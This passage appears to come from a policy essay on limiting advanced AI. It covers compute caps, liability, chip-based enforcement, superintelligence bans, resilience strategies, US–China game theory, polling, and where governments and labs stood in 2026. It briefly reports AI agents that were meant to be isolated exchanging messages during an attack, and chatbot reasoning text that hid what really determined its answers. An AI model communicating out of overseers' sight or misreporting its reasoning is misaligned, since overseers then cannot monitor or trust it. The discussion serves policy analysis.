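| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above the limits on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

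The exemption for passive systems would be hard to apply. Because tools can easily be turned into agents, Aguirre requires that the system could do very little on its own "even under modest modification". Auto-GPT turned GPT-4 into an agent with a short program, so hardly any capable chatbot would qualify if regulators read the condition strictly. If they read it loosely, a developer could sell a passive model knowing that customers would quickly turn it into an agent.

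Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds the company's wealth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million. Aguirre would therefore make executives and directors personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous work. He regards liability as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they prepare regulation.

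### Capping computing power

Aguirre's strictest measure would prohibit training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Applying these limits does not require anyone to judge whether a system is general. The second limit, which by his figures corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, is meant to prevent a system from working too fast for people to control.

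In March 2025 the training cap was higher than the amount used for any existing model. By September 2025, the largest estimate published by the research group Epoch AI was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. If the largest amount grows fivefold a year, the time it takes to double is

log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months. On that trend, developers would have reached the cap in early 2026 and used two and a half times as much by September. This is a projection, since companies often do not disclose the figures, but a government that adopted the cap in late 2026 might have to outlaw models already on sale. Aguirre allows for adjusting the number.

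Narrow systems would have plenty of room under the cap. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Based on that estimate and Aguirre's ratio of GPT-4's compute to AlphaFold's, the cap is about five million times what DeepMind used for AlphaFold.

Aguirre counts more than the final training run toward the cap. A distilled model's total includes the computation used for the large model it learned from, because developers could otherwise easily use distillation to evade the cap.

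The chips could help enforce the rules. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key and could stop working after a set amount of computation unless an authority renewed its permission. The authority could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Aguirre would start with American law, then seek an agreement with China and other countries, and create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Companies would report their use of computing power without having to reveal their models or data.

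He expects the caps to become harder to maintain. One study he cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable general models, the cap would have to fall just as quickly to keep out the same abilities:

| Years after adoption | Training cap needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 |
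| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 10^25 |

After five years, the prohibition would start at about half the compute used to train GPT-4. Far more companies could afford a training run of that size, so inspectors would have many more places to watch.

Computing power is also a poor measure of breadth. Every general model on sale in early 2025 was below Aguirre's cap, and a small model can be dangerous if it designs toxic compounds. The limit on running speed applies to all the connected parts of a system together, so inspectors would have to know which parts are connected. That can be difficult, because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages during the Hugging Face attack.

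### Banning superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should remain until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An institute newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

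People with such different politics could sign the statement partly because it leaves so much open. It does not specify how to recognise superintelligence before somebody builds it, or how much agreement among scientists would be enough. It also would not stop a developer from building a general system at human level.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an agreement with a limit on computation, an international agency and protection for whistleblowers. Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that governments could enforce a ban because the industry depends on so few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Large data centres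 also show up in satellite images. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with sanctions and export controls.

Miotti compares this with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But ten countries have built them, although South Africa later dismantled its own. So the comparison is better evidence that governments can refrain from using a weapon than that they can stop others from building one. This matters because Miotti thinks that merely building superintelligence would be disastrous.

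Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on AI's social effects, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He objects that no test separates superintelligence from existing AI, or the research that leads to it from other research, so a ban would have to stop almost everything. He also says nobody can tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is training a model or handling Amazon's orders. He would regulate harmful uses of AI instead.

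His point about testing is serious. A computing cap avoids the problem by prohibiting something measurable, but it may prohibit too much or too little. His point about data centres is weaker, because Miotti also wants to track the chips, and a company that streams films has little use for tens of thousands of the most advanced ones. But the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors would still need records of what the chips were doing. Scher (2025), who supports a treaty, also admits in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

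Kaplan's reassurances about the technology are less convincing. He notes correctly that self-improvement must reach a limit, just as a web browser cannot load a page before the user asks for it, but that limit could be far above human ability. He also says that users can now follow a chatbot's reasoning by reading the text it displays while it works, but Relins and Birks cite several experiments in which this text left out what had really determined the answer.

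### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They see that AI is already strictly limited where mistakes could do serious harm, as in the FDA's supervision of medical devices, and they support new rules for similar uses. But they reject nonproliferation, their term for any policy that restricts who can have powerful AI.

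They argue that such a policy would be very hard to enforce, because the methods for building capable models are widely known and costs keep falling. It would also leave a few companies in control, and one flaw in a model used by thousands of products could affect them all. They would rather spend money on resilience, preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include early-warning systems, duties to report accidents and better AI tools for people who defend computer networks.

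Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that weigh AI's benefits against a probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to estimate that probability from, and experts' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. They acknowledge that one of their proposals, encouraging open models, does not fully meet that standard. It would spread power more widely, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

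*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to restrict more and more of what people may publish. The paper also notes that the American government once tried to limit encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

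Aguirre disagrees because he thinks advanced chips are the bottleneck and are easier to control than uranium. Both sides are partly right. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy it, retrain it or connect it to a program that makes it an agent, and controls on chips cannot reverse that. But a developer still needs a great many chips to train a leading model, whether or not it plans to publish the result. The short lead of private models over published ones is therefore a strong argument against restricting access to finished models and a weaker one against a worldwide cap on training. A breakthrough that greatly reduced the computation needed for training would also defeat the cap.

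Resilience measures, such as keeping copies of hospital records, can help people recover from a cyberattack but not from an event that kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have done too little to build resilience, which takes money and cooperation between many agencies.

### Competition with China

Many opponents of limits argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a version of this argument without naming China. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries get better at attacking.

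Campaigners for a ban reply that informed governments would not want to race. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, says they would want to join a treaty "out of fear for their own lives". It also notes that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies.

A calculation with invented values shows how much depends on what governments believe about the risk. Suppose a country gains 100 units if it alone builds superintelligence safely, 50 if both countries do, 60 if neither does and both use narrow tools, and nothing if only its rival succeeds. Every country loses 1,000 units in a catastrophe. The table shows the expected value to one country at two levels of risk. At both levels, the risk is higher if both countries build, because they hurry.

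| Our choice and the rival's | Risk of 5% if one builds, 7% if both do | Risk of 1% if one builds, 2% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 | 60 |
| We build, the rival stops | 45 | 89 |
| We stop, the rival builds | −50 | −10 |
| Both build | −23.5 | 29 |

At the higher risk, each country does best by matching the other's choice to stop or build, so a treaty could hold as long as each side could check on the other. At the lower risk, each country does better by building regardless of what its rival does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. A treaty would then need both inspections and penalties large enough to remove the advantage of cheating.

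Evidence of danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) bases its proposal on dangers including extinction, war and misuse. But a government that believes the risk is small, or thinks its own engineers can avoid it, has little reason to sign.

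### What the public and researchers think

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 and found strong support for limits (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and very few believed that superhuman AI would never arrive. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, according to figures quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025).

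In February 2026, the institute asked another 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). The campaign's website reports that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until its developers met a condition, and that people preferred human control to speed by eight to one (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

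With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than about three percentage points. The wording is a bigger concern, especially as the institute campaigns for the limits it asked about. Few people will say that a company should build something before it is safe, and people with views in between can't express them when choosing between two opposing statements. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a drawback, such as waiting longer for new medicines. Someone who opposes superhuman AI may also be happy with today's general chatbots.

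The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which does not campaign on the issue, found more mixed opinions in a nationally representative online survey. American adults saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in the university's 2022 survey.

Researchers' answers also depend on the question. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. In it, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control AGI systems. Many researchers apparently want to put safety first without a ban on AGI research.

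### Where governments and laboratories stood in late 2026

The American government relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. According to Miotti, it set up voluntary reviews of new models because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at breaking into computer systems. It then made an exception and used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a weaker version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off. Newer versions of Fable later went on sale, so the controls did not limit general AI for long.

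On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary, and no court can enforce it. New York's RAISE Act, a binding law for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The British government's September update on AI listed no bill on such models. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law.

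The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios. This is far from a treaty on computing power, but a treaty would first need some contact of this kind.

The laboratories' leaders were more willing to discuss limits than they had been a year earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to accept evaluators too, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. But it is hard for one company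 to hold back alone, as Anthropic's own record shows. In February it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Amodei's proposals concern how fast general systems improve and who inspects them, and would not require any company to build narrow ones instead.
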